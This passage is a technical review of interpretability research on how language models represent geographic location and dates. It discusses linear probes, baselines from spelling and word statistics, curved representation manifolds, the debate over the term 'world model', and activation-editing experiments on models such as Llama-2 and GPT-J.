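With two pairs of places, scores from a Google model correlated with true latitude at 0.80 and with true longitude at 0.94. The model ordered about 81% of pairs of places correctly by latitude and 90% by longitude. Some landmarks ended up far from their true positions. The Statue of Liberty was one of them, perhaps because it has many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

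For dates, Feuerstein and colleagues used State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019. With three pairs of speeches, a Voyage AI model ordered about 90% of pairs correctly, and an OpenAI model about 80%. In a second test, on daily news from May 2020 to October 2025, an axis ordered the days between its endpoints well but failed on days before or after them. The researchers suggest that such an axis follows the changing topics of a period instead of measuring time in general. The same could be true of a probe trained on headlines, since its training and test headlines come from the same years.

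Results from newer generative models are harder to compare with those from Llama-2. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) includes OpenAI's GPT-OSS and reports that errors in predicted coordinates fall after training on location descriptions. Its probes are nonlinear, so it doesn't test whether a weighted sum would be enough. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a ridge probe locates held-out Manhattan intersections with an R² of 0.988, far above the 0.36 for New York places in Llama-2-70B. But the same probe reached 0.53 for latitude and 0.47 for longitude in an untrained network with the same design, so a good part of the score doesn't depend on anything the network learned.

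### How a curve can have a linear readout

A linear readout can be accurate even when the vectors lie along a curve. Suppose a model represents each date by the vector (t, t²), where t increases linearly with time from −1 in 1950 to 1 in 2020. These vectors lie on a parabola, but a linear readout with weights of 1 and 0 returns t exactly because it ignores the second coordinate.

The bend even helps, because it allows a readout to pick out dates near the middle. The readout 1 − t², with weights 0 and −1 and constant 1, is highest in 1985 and falls off on both sides. If the vectors lay evenly along a straight line, every readout would rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, propose this as a reason for models to bend a one-dimensional scale through many dimensions, because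 later layers begin with linear operations, which can compute more functions of the date from a curve than from a straight line.

Longitude is harder because it wraps around. Fiji is at about 178° E and Samoa at about 172° W, so they are only 10 degrees apart, but their labels are 178 and −172. If a model gives the two countries similar vectors, a linear readout with moderate weights will return similar numbers for both, and at least one will be far off. This hardly affects R² for places worldwide because few of them are near the 180-degree line. A better approach is to use one linear readout for the cosine of the longitude and another for the sine. Fiji then has the values −1.00 and 0.03, and Samoa −0.99 and −0.14. Computing the longitude from these two values takes a nonlinear step.

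Feuerstein and colleagues looked for such a loop by dividing the world's cities into three arcs, each with its own axis. The cities' scores on these axes correlated with their order at 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.70 from Budapest to Tokyo and 0.93 from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. The researchers suggest that the model may represent longitude as a circle, since the correlation was highest on the arc that crosses the 180-degree line. But there are few large cities in the Pacific, so this result may mostly reflect the west-to-east order of American cities, which a straight axis could also produce.

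### Why the representations bend

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, attribute the curves to the training text. In Wikipedia, the association between two years, meaning how often they appear near each other after adjusting for how common each one is, is approximately a function of the number of years between them. It falls off roughly exponentially as that gap grows. The researchers prove that when the association depends only on the gap, word vectors learned from it follow waves, with one slow wave along the largest principal component and faster waves along smaller ones.

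A linear probe can add these waves up to approximate the year. The calculation is easiest for a timeline whose ends join up, with x running from −1 to 1:

x = (2/π) × [sin(πx) − sin(2πx)/2 + sin(3πx)/3 − …]

The first wave alone gives an R² of 0.61, the first two give 0.76, and the first ten give 0.94. After that, doubling the number of waves roughly halves the remaining squared error. For a two-dimensional map, halving the error takes about four times as many components. This helps explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes improved gradually as they added principal components.

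The predictions matched the results well in word vectors trained on Wikipedia. When Karkada and colleagues fitted unpenalized probes to 60 years and tested them on 60 others, the training error fell at about the predicted rate. Once the number of components reached 60, the probes fitted the training years perfectly and their test error rose sharply. The curve of years also had kinks at the two world wars, probably because so many articles discuss the wars that those years don't follow the general pattern.

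The researchers found similar curves for years and slow variation across the map for US states in Google's Gemma 2 2B. The match isn't perfect. Gemma splits years into digits, so it gives similar vectors to 1735, 1835 and 1935. The largest component of its vectors for the states separates multi-token names, such as "West Virginia", from single-token names.

### Unevenly spaced scales

Positions along a curve can also be unevenly spaced. Modell and colleagues studied how GPT-2 represents the years from 1900 to 1999 when they appear in text. The years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart. The distances fitted the formula log(2019 − year) with a correlation of 0.99, where 2019 is the year of the model's release. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Modell and colleagues adopted the formula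 after even spacing did not fit, so it is more a description of this one model than a tested prediction.

A trained probe can hide uneven spacing, because its weights are chosen to make the output match evenly spaced labels. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of reducing the vectors for written numbers to a single line. The first uses the largest principal component, which is computed without the labels, and the second uses partial least squares, a linear probe fitted to them. The paper then measures how the gaps between successive powers of ten change along each line. The ratio of each gap to the one before it is 10 if the vectors preserve the true spacing and 1 if the spacing is logarithmic.

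| Model | Ratio without labels | Ratio with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |

Without labels, the scale was roughly logarithmic or more compressed. With labels, it was less compressed in all three models, although the figure for Mistral is very uncertain. The two methods used different layers, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

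AlQuabeh and colleagues then asked models for the birth years of celebrities and applied the probe to the vector at the question mark. The probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the true years in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.03 in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. For the populations of cities and countries, the rank correlation was about 0.6 in both models.

In the larger model, the gaps between groups of birth years shrank towards the present, the opposite of the pattern in GPT-2. The researchers interpret this as compression. But they divided the celebrities into four groups of equal size, and if most of them were born recently, the later groups are also closer together in actual years. An evenly spaced encoding would then also produce shrinking gaps.

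### Finding the curve and moving along it

A standard probe asks how well a weighted sum predicts the year. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, instead searches for whichever functions of the year a weighted sum can predict best. The method looks for a smooth function f and weights w that minimize the squared difference between f(year) and the readout, with penalties on large weights and on wiggly functions. It then looks for the next best function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Regressing the vectors on these functions gives a direction u for each one, and together they trace out a curve:

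curve(year) = u₁f₁(year) + u₂f₂(year) + u₃f₃(year) + …

Modell applied this method to Llama-2-7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books and 17,381 US places from Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets. For dates, the most predictable function was close to the year itself, so the standard probe had found the best single readout. For places, the best function was more predictable than either latitude or longitude, which suggests these aren't the most natural axes for the model.

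Combinations of the leading functions roughly pick out individual decades and many individual states. The readouts for decades are fairly weak, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on held-out works, but they show that the vectors encode more than a position on a straight timeline. They also fit a conjecture by Gurnee and Tegmark that models encode positions as combinations of reference points at several scales, such as countries, states and cities.

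To test whether the model uses the curve, Modell took 1,400 works from the test set and prompted the model for their release dates. During each run, he changed the vector at the last token of the title:

new vector = old vector + 100 × curve(target year)

He repeated this for target years from 1950 to 2020 at each of the 32 layers, and counted an answer as a success if it was within two years of the target. The interventions shifted answers towards the target years, but success varied considerably with the target. They rarely stopped the model from answering with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s. Modell doesn't report a comparison with steering along a straight line, so the bends in the curve may not be what makes the method work.

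The interventions worked best between layers 8 and 14, depending on the work's true decade. Their effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and disappeared by layer 20, even though release dates remain about as readable in the later layers. One would expect this if attention heads in the middle of the network copy the date from the title to the final position.

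## How much of the map comes from spelling, country membership and word statistics

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes could score well even if the model contained no map. The subject representation might encode only which country a place is in, the spelling of its name might be a clue to its location, or the vectors might merely reflect which words tend to appear together in text.

### Country membership

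Gurnee and Tegmark raise this objection themselves. Suppose a model encodes location only through one feature per country, which is 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. With three countries, every place in France has the vector (1, 0, 0), every place in Kenya (0, 1, 0) and every place in Japan (0, 0, 1). A probe can then use these readouts:

latitude = 47h₁ + 0h₂ + 36h₃

longitude = 2h₁ + 38h₂ + 138h₃

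The probe's predictions put every French place at 47° N, 2° E, near the center of France. The model has only sorted places by country, and the probe has learned the countries' locations from its training labels.

Such a probe can still get a very high score, as these six cities show.

| City | True latitude | Predicted latitude |
|---|---|---|
| Lille | 51 | 47 |
| Marseille | 43 | 47 |
| Lodwar | 3 | 0 |
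| Mombasa | −4 | 0 |
| Sapporo | 43 | 36 |
| Kagoshima | 32 | 36 |

The squared errors sum to 122 and the squared distances from the mean latitude sum to 2,644, so R² is 1 − 122/2,644, or about 0.95. The result is similar on real data. *World Properties without World Models* reports that placing each of Gurnee and Tegmark's world places at the average position of the training places in its true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. A probe on Llama-2-7B gets 0.88 for both. A high R² is therefore not evidence against the objection.

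Leaving a whole country out of the probe's training data is a better test. If Portugal had its own feature and were left out, ridge regression would give that feature a weight of zero, and the probe's prediction for Lisbon would not reflect where Portugal is. If the vectors encode position itself, weights learned from other countries should also work for Portugal.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test on all six datasets, leaving out one region or period at a time. The table gives the average proximity error for Llama-2-70B, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

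| Dataset | Left out | Error when in the training data | Error when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | One country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | One state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | One borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | One century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | One decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| *New York Times* headlines | One year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

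Leaving a country out of the probe's training data more than doubles the error on that country, but the error stays far below chance, so separate country features can't be the whole explanation. For New York, the probe is only slightly better than chance on a borough it wasn't trained on. Leaving out a century makes almost no difference to the error.

Gurnee and Tegmark found that the probe placed countries and states missing from its training data in roughly the right direction but not in the right place. They conclude that relative position carries over to new regions but absolute position does not. They call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into degrees. They also concede that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features could produce the same result if the features don't follow national borders. For example, Portugal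 might share features such as "Iberian" and "southern European" with Spain, so a probe trained on Spain would put Portugal in about the right area.

*World Properties without World Models* makes the test harder by holding out whole continents. R² for Llama-2-7B then falls from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the mean. For half of the European places, the predicted latitude is off by more than 34 degrees. This rules out a single pair of straight directions for latitude and longitude that works everywhere, but a curved map is still possible, because a linear readout fitted to one part of a curve can fail badly on another.

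Dates show a similar pattern. When the study left out a period but trained on earlier and later ones, the median error in year of death was between 97 and 133 years, close to the 101 years for a random split. The error rose to 509 years when the study left out the earliest period and 337 when it left out the latest, where the probe had to extrapolate. Most of the centuries that Gurnee and Tegmark left out also fell between periods in the training data, which may be why their error hardly changed.

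Gurnee and Tegmark also left entire types of entity out of the probe's training data, to test whether it was combining unrelated latitude directions for, say, cities and lakes. In Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places, from 0.173 to 0.203 for US places and from 0.266 to 0.322 for New York. It stayed at 0.149 for historical figures. The main exception was songs, films and books, where it rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The probe still predicted the order of these works well, and the types are unevenly spread over time, so they suspect a constant offset. Cities and lakes seem to share much of their encoding. But this test doesn't address country membership, because a French lake and a French city would share the feature for France.

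*World Properties without World Models* tests whether the activation vectors contain anything about location beyond country. It predicts each coordinate of the vectors from a place's country, subtracts the prediction, and fits a new probe to what is left. In Llama-2-7B, R² drops to 0.01 or less, but among places in the same country, the new probe's predictions still correlate with true latitude at 0.55 and with true longitude at 0.53. For latitude, R² is low because differences within countries make up only about 4% of the variance. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of that 4%, or roughly 1% of the total.

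So the vectors encode position within countries, but this barely affects R² for the whole world. The ordinary probe's correlations within countries are only 0.35 and 0.23, probably because getting the country right reduces its squared error much more than getting the position within the country right. The high scores for US places are also evidence that the vectors encode position within countries, because country membership can't raise those scores, although state membership can.

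The study applies the same analysis to historical figures. A person's century predicts their year of death with an R² of 1.00, and within centuries the correlation is at most 0.12 for every kind of vector tested. This comparison is less informative than the one for countries, because a century is just a rounded date and would predict the year almost perfectly whatever the model encoded. The probe's median error for Llama-2-7B is also large, at about 95 years, so we shouldn't expect it to order people within a century.

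### Spelling

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control task, a common check on probes. It gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, so a probe can do well only by memorizing each word's label. In one comparison, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's part-of-speech accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than the linear probe's that the vectors encode parts of speech.

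*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task with random labels is unnatural and that the best strategy for it is pure memorization. A more basic limitation for probes on places is that no probe can predict random labels for places it wasn't trained on, so a control task can't show whether the names of new places contain clues to their true location.

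Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures those clues directly by predicting coordinates from counts of every two- to four-character sequence in a name, without using a language model. Kagoshima and Hiroshima, for instance, share the sequences "shim" and "hima", which a decoder can learn to associate with Japan. Garg tries ridge regression and two nonlinear methods, picks the best one using part of the training data, and takes its R² on the same held-out names that Gurnee and Tegmark used as the floor.

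The next step is to calculate how much of the remaining range the probe recovers:

share = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best possible score from the full input, which Garg sets at 1. For world places in Llama-2-7B, the probe scores 0.88 and the floor is 0.61. The probe covers 0.27 of the 0.39 between the floor and the ceiling, a share of 0.69, or 0.70 with unrounded scores.

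| Dataset | Floor | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | Share, 7B | Share, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

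A decoder that uses only spelling reaches about two-thirds of the 7B model's R² for world places and three-quarters of it for historical figures. The score for world places may be high partly because about a quarter of them came with a state or province, which both the decoder and the language model could use. Rewritten names such as "Iowa's Dallas County" still contain it. The decoder scores low on songs, films and books, possibly because the test set contains only artists and authors who are absent from the training data.

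For New York, the 7B probe does worse than spelling. This can happen because the probe uses only the last token's vector, which may not preserve a borough name or number that appears earlier. The 70B probe scores 0.36, within the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. As Garg points out, the largest model's relative advantage on New York may simply come from making better use of the borough names and numbers. Gurnee and Tegmark had taken it as a sign that sufficiently large models could form detailed maps of individual cities. The near-chance error on boroughs left out of training also suggests that these probes aren't using a map of the city.

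If a perfect score is impossible, for example because several places have the same name, setting the ceiling at 1 makes positive shares too low. With a ceiling of 0.95, the share for world places in the 7B model would be about 0.8 instead of 0.7. The floor may also be too low, which would make the shares too high. A better spelling decoder might reach 0.70, and the share would then fall from 0.7 to 0.6. The shares are therefore approximate, but the choice of ceiling and floor doesn't affect the direct comparison for New York.

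Spelling and country membership also overlap as explanations, because character sequences often reveal a language, and a language narrows down the country. The floor measures only how much of the score can be reached without information about exact locations, so a high floor doesn't show that the model relies on spelling. A model could encode exactly where Kagoshima is even though the name reveals the country.

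### Word statistics

Static word vectors, such as those from Word2Vec and GloVe, are another baseline because they reflect only which words appear near each other in text. *World Properties without World Models* averages the vectors of the words in each name and fits ridge probes to the averages. On Gurnee and Tegmark's data, these probes reach an R² of 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death, depending on the word-vector method.

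These scores, from word vectors learned from billions of words of text, are no higher than the floors of 0.61 and 0.60 that Garg got from counts of letter sequences. The comparison is inexact, because Garg also tried nonlinear decoders and the word vectors don't cover every name. It's hard to tell how much of the word vectors' scores comes from the contexts in which the words appear, and how much from the mere presence of certain words in the names.

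Wikipedia2Vec avoids this problem by giving each Wikipedia article its own vector, which is trained to predict the words around links to the article and the other articles it is linked with. The spelling of the title does not directly affect the vector. The table compares Wikipedia2Vec vectors with the two language models on the places and people that have them.

| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, people |
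|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the name's words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B's R² on coordinates and come close to Llama-2-7B's on year of death. But their median error for places is twice Pythia's and three times Llama's, so the language models are more precise than the R² comparison suggests.

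The entity vectors also have two advantages over a language model. The researcher has already matched each name to the right article, whereas a language model has to identify the place or person from the name alone. The vectors were trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the data. The study therefore treats them as proof that fixed word associations can carry this much information, not as a fair comparison with a language model.

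Some of the associations are easy to understand. The names of places further east are more similar to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of places further west to words for American universities and cities. The names of places further south are more similar to "dengue" and "Madagascar". A place name's similarity to a single word can have a correlation of up to 0.45 with latitude or longitude.

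Averaged word vectors explain position within countries less well. After removing country from Llama-2-7B's activations, the study also removed whatever the word vectors could still predict, which lowered the correlations within countries from 0.55 to 0.46 for latitude and from 0.53 to 0.39 for longitude. So most of the ordering within countries comes from something that averaged word vectors don't contain, although richer word statistics might contain it.

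The theory by Karkada and colleagues, in which the association between two words depends only on their distance in time or space, explains why word statistics contain timelines and maps at all. They also found that the words don't even have to appear together. They took a table of associations between 25,000 words from Wikipedia, deleted all the entries that pair one month with another, and computed word vectors with 1,000 coordinates. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (The researchers left out "May", which has other meanings.)

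Their explanation is that many other words also depend on the season. Suppose the year has two equal halves. "Ski" and "December" are each 1.8 times as frequent as usual in the winter half and 0.2 times as frequent in the summer half, and "August" is the reverse. If the words otherwise occur independently, "ski" and "December" appear together

(1.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ÷ 2 = 1.64

times as often as chance would predict. For "ski" and "August", the figure is

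(1.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.8) ÷ 2 = 0.36

A model can therefore learn from words such as "ski" that December and August are far apart in the year, even if no text mentions both months. Karkada and colleagues could still reconstruct the months' order when they kept only the months and a few highly seasonal words, but not when they replaced the seasonal words with the words "one" to "seventeen".

They suggest that geography works similarly. Marseille and Nice could end up with similar vectors because both appear near words about Provence, even if few texts mention the two cities together. The pattern would then come from thousands of words, and removing a few would hardly change it.

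### The dispute over the term "world model"

Gurnee and Tegmark ask whether a language model learns "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or coherent representations of the real world. They find evidence for coherent representations and conclude that modern models possess "basic ingredients of a world model", but they don't claim to have found a complete one. They conjecture that the model uses its map and timeline as part of a larger causal model for inference and prediction, but say they haven't shown this.

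Gurnee and Tegmark also objected that earlier research with word vectors covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. That objection no longer holds, because *World Properties without World Models* gets much of the effect from static vectors on their own data. The study argues that neither accurate probes nor success on held-out places can distinguish a representation of the world from word associations. But it doesn't conclude that language models have no world model. Llama's advantage over static vectors could come from a more sophisticated encoding of word associations or from something different in kind, and the study's comparisons can't fully separate the two.

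Part of the disagreement is about what the term requires. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a fairly undemanding definition. A network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear readout, maps its internal state to a simplified description of the world. To exclude trivial cases, they add three conditions:

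- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function can extract the same description directly from the network's input.
- It is *emergent* if no such function can extract it from the output, as would happen if the network's task were to report coordinates.
- It is *causal* if it helps determine some aspect of the output, which only interventions can establish.

Li and colleagues use Gurnee and Tegmark's result to illustrate the difficulty with the first condition. Co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear model of geography, so showing that the language model has learned its map would take more work.

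Whether the map meets this condition depends on what counts as the input. When a language model processes "Caspian Sea", its input is the name, not a table of co-occurrences. Garg's spelling floor roughly measures what a simple function can extract from the name, and the probes for the world and the United States score well above it. By that standard, the model learned most of its map during training. If the input is the whole training text, a simple method can already extract a rough map from it, and only Llama's additional precision would count as learned.

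It can still be argued that the map is a world model, because the statistics have this form because of the world. Texts mention nearby places together because people travel, trade and fight wars more over short distances than long ones. Coordinates also summarize these statistics efficiently. Gurnee and Tegmark's 39,585 world places form about 783 million pairs, but two coordinates per place are only 79,170 numbers. A network that has to predict text with limited capacity could therefore use much less of it by encoding positions. On this view, Karkada and colleagues' theory explains how a map arises and gives no reason to deny that there is one.

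The counterargument is that a summary of word associations should give wrong locations where those associations don't match geography, while a map should still give the right ones. The island of Réunion is part of France and its people speak French, but it lies in the Indian Ocean at 21° S. If a model has only grouped places by language and institutions, a probe should put the island's towns much too close to Paris. *World Properties without World Models* recommends tests of this kind, using places and people whose true location or date differs from what their names and associations would suggest. The failure on whole continents is evidence against a map with one set of coordinates for every region. But the ordering within countries remains after removing both country and averaged word vectors, which suggests the model does more than sort places by country.

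## Editing an encoded attribute and watching the model's answers

An accurate probe can't show that a model uses the information it extracts, because fitting the probe doesn't involve the model's later layers. Suppose two coordinates of a person's vector both rise with birth year, but the later layers use only the first. A probe fitted to the second can predict birth years almost perfectly, even though that coordinate has no effect on the model's output.

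Editing an encoded attribute can show that the model uses it. The edit to the vector is the only difference from an ordinary run, so it must have caused any change in the answer. But a large enough edit in almost any direction will change the output, so a changed answer alone is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if the answer changes in the specific way the encoding predicts, such as to a later birth year, and a random edit of the same size doesn't have that effect.

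### Turning a trumpet into a guitar

Hernandez and colleagues edit a vector by running a relation's map backwards. Let s be the vector for Miles Davis and s′ the vector for the guitarist Cat Stevens, and let o and o′ be the model's final vectors for the two. If the map holds for both musicians, then

o = βWs + b

o′ = βWs′ + b

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the constant:

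o′ − o = βW(s′ − s)

The shift that takes Davis to Stevens, as far as this relation is concerned, is therefore

Δs = (1/β) × W⁻¹(o′ − o)

The researchers add the shift to the vector at "Davis" in "Miles Davis plays the" and let the run continue. The edit succeeds if the first token of "guitar" becomes the model's top prediction.

They change the formula in two ways. They leave out the factor 1/β because they found that edits needed magnifying to work well. Leaving it out makes the shift 2.25 times as long in GPT-J. They also use a low-rank inverse, as Chanin and colleagues do, keeping only the directions that W stretches most to avoid amplifying small errors. In GPT-J, edits worked better as the researchers kept more directions, up to about 256 out of 4,096, and then got worse.

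The edits succeeded 81% of the time in GPT-J, averaged over the 47 relations, although the maps' average faithfulness was only 0.59. The success rate was 92% to 94% for capitals, depending on the wording of the prompt, 90% for sports and 55% to 58% for occupations. The researchers chose the layer and the number of directions for each relation to maximize this rate, so 81% is the average at the method's best settings.

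The edited model also kept writing fluently. After the edit to Davis, it continued with "guitar live with his band". When the researchers changed Siri's encoded creator from Apple to Google, it wrote that Siri had become a huge success within Google Maps.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the whole vector at "Davis" with the one for Stevens, which should work about as well as any edit at that position can. For the relations they plotted, the edit's success closely tracked the swap's across layers. The swap replaces everything the vector encodes about Davis, while the edit changes the vector only along a limited set of directions, so those directions seem to contain most of the information from the name that the model uses to answer this question. The researchers also tested two versions of inserting a vector for the word "guitar" at the name's position. Neither showed the same pattern,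 which suggests that the edit does more than put the answer in the text.

Both the edit and the swap fail in late layers, probably because attention heads have already copied the relevant information from the name. A failed edit at a late layer therefore doesn't prove that the encoding is wrong.

### Why edits succeed more often than predictions match

Relations with faithful maps also tend to be easy to edit. Across relations, the correlation between faithfulness and edit success is 0.84 in GPT-J, 0.85 in GPT-2-XL and 0.83 in LLaMA-13B. Some of this agreement comes from tuning, because Hernandez and colleagues chose β to make the two scores agree as well as possible. Without scaling (β = 1), the correlation in GPT-J is only 0.58. It is 0.74 when they choose the layer and the number of directions to maximize faithfulness instead of edit success.

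Editing is also an easier task than prediction. To count as faithful, the map has to produce the right token without the layers it approximates. After an edit, those layers still run and can turn a roughly correct vector into a clear answer. The edit also starts with more information, because it uses the model's own final vector for a guitarist, whereas in prediction the map has to identify the instrument. An error in the constant b doesn't affect the edit, which depends only on the difference between two outputs.

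The earlier tanh example of β shows why an inaccurate slope does little harm. Here a positive output stands for "trumpet" and a negative one for "guitar", with Davis at s = 1 and Stevens at s = −1. The outputs differ by −1.52 and the averaged slope is 0.42, so the inverse gives a shift of −3.6. Dividing this by β = 1.81 would give the correct shift of −2. Without the division, Davis ends up at −2.6 instead of −1, but the output there is −0.99, which still means "guitar".

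A high success rate for edits is thus evidence that the model's answers depend on the directions the map identifies. It is weaker evidence that the computation between the name and the answer is linear, because the edit leaves that computation in place.

### Single neurons for dates and places

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons in the model that act like probes. Each MLP neuron has input weights, which act as a linear readout, and output weights, which set the direction it adds to the residual stream. They searched for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's weights. In layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, they found a neuron whose weights give a readout that correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Nobody trained this neuron to track dates, and Gurnee and Tegmark consider such neurons very strong evidence that the model has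 learned and uses features of space and time.

They tested this neuron on a song, a film and a book, using prompts that name the work and its creator and end in "was written in 19", so that the next token gives the decade. They held the neuron's activation at one value throughout the prompt, then repeated this for a range of values. Changing the activation of this one neuron was enough to change the most likely decade for all three works.

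Editing a single neuron can change the decade the model predicts, but the experiment covers only three works. The researchers also held the neuron fixed at every token, including the final "19", so the edit may have affected the next digit the model wrote rather than the date encoded at the title. Editing only the title's vector, as Modell did when steering release dates along a curve, better separates these two possibilities.

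In their other experiment, they set neurons to zero while the model processed Wikipedia articles. For each of two space neurons and two time neurons, they list the ten places in the text where the model's next-token loss rose most. The largest increase for one of the space neurons was 2.1, which means the probability of the correct token fell to about an eighth of its former value.

| Neuron set to zero | What the correct token was in the ten worst cases |
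|---|---|
| Space neuron, layer 20 (no. 7573) | A code for a type of climate in seven |
| Space neuron, layer 20 (no. 7423) | "Europe", "Western" or "Southern" in seven |
| Time neuron, layer 18 (no. 9387) | Mostly the first word of a song or album title, never a date |
| Time neuron, layer 19 (no. 3610) | Part of a year in two, mostly parts of titles in the others |

The cases for the space neurons at least concern geography. For example, "Europe" is the correct token after a passage describes Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes. The climate codes are weaker evidence, since most of those passages have just described the climate in words. For the time neurons, the worst cases mostly follow phrases such as "the third single from the album". A release date might help to identify the album, but these neurons might also respond to music writing in general.

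A list of the ten worst cases can't settle this, because any neuron that affects the output has such a list, and people can usually find a theme in it. The researchers don't report the average increase in loss on dates and places compared with other text, or give the same lists for randomly chosen neurons. The ablations therefore add little evidence beyond the experiment on decades.

### Directions that predict the model's own answers

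Heinzerling and Inui (2024) tested numerical attributes more systematically in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. They asked four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters questions about 1,000 well-known people or places per attribute, such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They saved the vector at the last token of each name, about 30% of the way through the layers, and labeled it with the number the model gave in its answer, even when that number was wrong. Their regression therefore predicts the model's answer, which is more relevant to whether the model uses the encoded attribute than predicting the true value would be.

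The method, partial least squares, first finds the direction whose readout has the largest covariance with the answers. Covariance is high when two quantities vary together and each varies a lot. Each coordinate's weight in this direction is proportional to its own covariance with the answers. In the earlier example with three training places, the weights are in the ratio 80 to 0.06, so the direction nearly coincides with the coordinate that tracks latitude. The method then removes what this direction accounts for from the vectors and searches the remainder for the next direction. The prediction is a weighted sum of the readouts along all the directions, so it is still linear.

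Principal component analysis does not use the answers. Heinzerling and Inui report that Gurnee and Tegmark needed 50 to 100 principal components. Partial least squares needs far fewer components, as the results for Llama-2-13B show.

| Attribute | Highest R² | Directions needed for 95% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 4 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 4 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 5 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 6 |
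| Population | 0.79 | 4 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 2 |

In all four models, two to six directions were enough to reach 95% of the highest R². Regressions on shuffled answers or random vectors failed. Each direction in this model has 5,120 fitted weights, so even a few directions involve many weights. The labels are the model's own answers, so errors in those answers can't explain the low score for elevation. Either the vector encodes elevation in a form that a linear readout can't recover, or the model works it out at later layers.

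### Moving Karl Popper's birth year

To test whether the directions affect the output, Heinzerling and Inui add a multiple of one direction u to the vector and ask the question again:

new vector = old vector + αu

They use 80 values of α, spanning the range found in the training data. They edit five neighboring layers and up to four tokens, because later layers can partly restore a value that an edit has removed. One of the edited tokens comes after the name, so some of the edit's effect may bypass the subject representation.

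Without an edit, Llama-2-13B correctly answers that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. The table shows its answers after edits along two of the six directions tested, with α rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| α | Along direction 1 | Along direction 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1968 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1957 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
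| −0.1 | 1887 | 1882 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.8 | 1888 | 1880 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |

As α increases, the years mostly move the right way, but in very uneven steps. Along direction 5, the answer stays at 1882 over a long stretch of negative α values and jumps by more than 40 years near the top of the range. Along direction 1, it falls to 1619 and then comes back to 1888. Direction 5 steers the year more steadily than direction 1, even though direction 1 has the highest covariance with the model's answers. The rank correlation between α and the year is 0.98 for direction 5, 0.91 for direction 1 and only 0.39 for direction 6.

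Rank correlation ignores the size of the steps, so a high value doesn't mean that an edit is precise. The correlation is also 0.98 for the population of Zittau, a small town in Germany, yet the model answers 40,000 without an edit, 1.3 billion with α at 0.2, and 7.5 billion from 0.5 onwards. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the model favors numbers that are common in its training text, such as the populations of China and the world. They call the representation monotonic, meaning that a larger shift gives a larger answer. Equal shifts don't change the answer by equal amounts, so the representation isn't linear in that sense.

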